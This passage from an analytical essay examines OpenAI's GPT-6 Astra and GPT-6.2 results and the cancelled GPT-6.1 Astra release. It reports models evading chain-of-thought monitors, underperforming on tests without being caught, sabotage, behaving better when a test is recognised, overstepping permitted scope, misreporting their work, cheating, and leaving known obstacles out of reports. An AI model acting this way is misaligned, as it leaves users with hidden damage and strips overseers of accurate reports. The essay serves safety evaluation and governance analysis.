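That difference grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt were independent, a model with the old rate would have about a 2% chance of resisting 100 attacks in a row (0.9623^100), while one with the new rate would have an 81% chance. Even at the new rate, the chance of resisting 1,000 attacks would be about 12%. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the attacker can adjust its approach after each answer, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on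 that test.

In another jailbreak test, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacking model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks. This is a sensible precaution, though skilled people may still find approaches that neither attacking model tried.

### What became harder to see

OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Both models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitoring system can check this text for signs of misconduct. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

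When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and sometimes went undetected while carrying out sabotage tasks. They found no sign that it hid messages inside ordinary text, which suggests it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning.

This makes some of the good results harder to interpret. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times on the same tasks. If the monitor catches 80 cases from the older model and 40 from the newer one, the newer model gets half as many flags even though it behaves no better. The simulation with Codex tasks could have exaggerated Astra's improvement in this way.

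OpenAI has two good replies. First, in most of the experiments that revealed the problem, OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitors, so those experiments show what the model can do when instructed rather than what it tends to do. Second, some of OpenAI's other tests measure what the model does rather than what it writes. For example, Astra never exceeded its permitted scope in the test of difficult or impossible tasks described earlier.

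A perfect score can still mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. A perfect score can also result from too few trials. For example, a hypothetical model that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

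### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had been aiming to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI's researchers raised the safety concerns during internal tests.

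Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second problem "scope authorization".

The two faults make each other worse. Suppose an agent is told to tidy a customer database and deletes some records without asking. If it admits this afterwards, the owner can restore them from a backup. If it reports that it changed nothing important, the owner may not find out until the backup is gone.

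The risk of undetected damage is the chance that the model oversteps multiplied by the chance that it then misreports what it did. Suppose that a model oversteps in 2% of tasks and misreports a quarter of those cases. Users would be left with a hidden problem in 0.5% of tasks. If both rates doubled, the figure would be 2%, four times as high. A modest decline on two separate tests can therefore add up to a much larger danger. (These rates are invented.)

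The decision was also easier than refusing to release any model at all would have been. OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the new version's improvements. This fits well with one of Stephen Gardiner's conditions for choosing by the worst outcome, that the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. OpenAI did lose something, since it was competing with Anthropic and Google for customers who want agents that can work alone, but its customers waited only seven weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra.

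### Why vetting users would not have helped

Vetting works when the danger comes from the user's intentions. An identity check can turn away a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers, but an agent could still delete a hospital's records while carrying out an honest employee's request.

Suppose that 100,000 customers each give an agent 100 tasks a month, and that the agent seriously oversteps in one task in 1,000. That makes 10,000 incidents a month. If the company vetted everyone and turned away 1,000 customers with bad intentions, there would still be 9,900 incidents. If it admitted only 1,000 carefully chosen organisations, the number would fall to 100, but only because the agent would do 1% as many tasks, with the same risk per task.

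Vetted users might even suffer worse incidents. A bank or a power company is more likely than an anonymous customer to pass a check and to give an agent access to something important. So are the security experts who received the strongest versions of Mythos and Astra.

The comparison with isotretinoin also no longer applies here. Doctors can withhold that drug from the patients it would harm, but the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was in the model itself and would have reached every user.

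A developer can instead isolate this kind of harm by limiting what the model can do. It can run the agent in a closed environment, give it access to only a few files, or require the agent to ask before any step that would be hard to undo. These limits help even if the model's conduct doesn't improve, but they make it less useful. If a task involved 40 such steps and the user needed 30 seconds to check each one, the checks would take 20 minutes. The main attraction of GPT-6.1 Astra was its ability to finish a difficult task by itself, and a user who has to approve everything does not get that benefit.

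Monitoring interferes less with the work, but it has to detect the problem in time, and OpenAI had just reported that its newest models were harder to monitor. The simplest check, reading the agent's own account of what it did, is also less reliable when the agent misreports its actions.

### Faulty brakes and outside oversight

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, researchers welcomed the cancellation but disagreed that a company should make such decisions alone. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing "that its brakes sometimes fail".

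The comparison explains well why vetting is the wrong remedy, because a good driver is no safer than a bad one when the brakes fail. It helps less in deciding how reliable an agent has to be. Every leading model sometimes exceeds its instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale after doing so in nearly half the runs of a difficult test. A rule that disqualified a model for any failure would stop companies from selling AI agents at all, and would amount to the zero-risk standard that the court rejected in *Pfizer*. Carmakers have official standards for braking, whereas OpenAI set its own standard and decided that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

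Baronchelli acknowledged that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely this model was to cause harm. He also warned that tests of a single agent may not predict how many agents will behave together, because he has found in his own research that group size can change the outcome. As agents interact, a small tendency to ignore limits could grow and become harder for people to notice or stop.

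Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, was pleased that a company would stop a release after poor safety test results, but wanted independent oversight of how it decides. He also warned against training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault, because the model might then pass them without behaving better elsewhere. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for government-led regulation with enforceable boundaries.

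Outsiders already do some of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research both examined how GPT-6 Astra behaved before its release, and the institute also studied how well people could monitor it. But neither could stop the release. An overseer who could would need access to unreleased models and to tests that went badly, which companies have reasons to keep private.

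The GPT-5.6 preview shows how such oversight could go wrong. The government influenced that release, but its process dealt with which customers could have the model. An overseer concerned with the model's conduct would have to set a maximum rate of overstepping on agreed tests and keep changing the tests so that companies could not simply train for them. It would also have to be fair to companies that report their own failures. If OpenAI had expected a fine for disclosing GPT-6.1 Astra's results, it might have looked less carefully for the problem.

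### Whether the fault was inseparable

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that both models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct, even though they were the company's most capable models yet for cybersecurity. This suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were not an unavoidable result of greater ability.

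An outside test also supports the new model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*).

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to explain by ability alone, and the best-behaved model is also one of the most capable. So a developer can greatly reduce cheating without making a model much less useful. Gray Swan is not fully independent, because it has worked with OpenAI on prompt injection tests, but it ranked all the companies' models on the same scenarios.

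If an agent cheated on 0.8% of ordinary tasks, a user who gave it 100 independent tasks would have a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating (1 − 0.992^100). The rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios.

Both new models, however, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work, a problem that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers under the heading "Blocker Deception". It closely resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. An engineer who is told that a repair is finished, but not that the agent was unable to run the final check, may deploy faulty software.

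OpenAI evidently thought the remaining fault was mild enough for release. Nobody can judge whether it was without seeing how GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra performed on the same test, so a published comparison would be more useful than the statement that one of them did not meet the standard.

The changes that Mowshowitz relays also do little to explain how OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct. The company increased monitoring and strengthened protection against distillation. After finding that its models had become easier to jailbreak, it also changed which high-risk requests they refuse. These measures concern misuse, or catching misconduct after it starts, rather than whether the model asks before it acts.

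EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the stricter cyber safeguards may interfere with some legitimate research on software flaws and some security testing. An engineer could therefore have an agent that behaves better but refuses more of their work.

Mowshowitz finds the new model's scores much less reassuring than they look. The model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks a similar score means OpenAI is losing ground. His worry is reasonable, but more tests of the same kind cannot settle it. Records of what agents do in real work, checked against the files and accounts they changed, would be better evidence because they do not rely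 on the agent's own report.

Overstepping looks separable with today's methods, because OpenAI has twice released a more capable model that overstepped less often than the one before, or about as rarely. Honest reporting looks only partly separable, possibly because developers train agents to finish tasks, and a report that makes the task sound finished may score better than one that admits a problem. If so, developers would need to change what the training rewards, since neither vetting nor a classifier on users' requests would fix the problem.

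### Use inside the company

A company that cancels a model's release can still run the model for research, let staff write software with it or use its answers to train a successor. By contrast, OpenAI never released one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in and then deactivated it altogether.

The break-in is also the clearest evidence that an unreleased model can hurt outsiders. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this matter and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants development to be safe both inside the company and after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

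OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes different safeguards for each stage. The company confines models to closed environments during research, tests their conduct and watches them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misconduct on a large scale after release. The tests before internal use are especially important for a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, because they take place before it can access the company's own systems.

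OpenAI's staff know more about a model's weaknesses than most customers do, and they can stop it quickly, but they give it more important work. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement, the part of its policy that covers the ability to advance AI research. A model that good at research can speed up work on its successor. If it also left known obstacles out of its reports on experiments, its mistakes could affect how the company trained the next model. This is close to the danger that AI Futures Notes describes.
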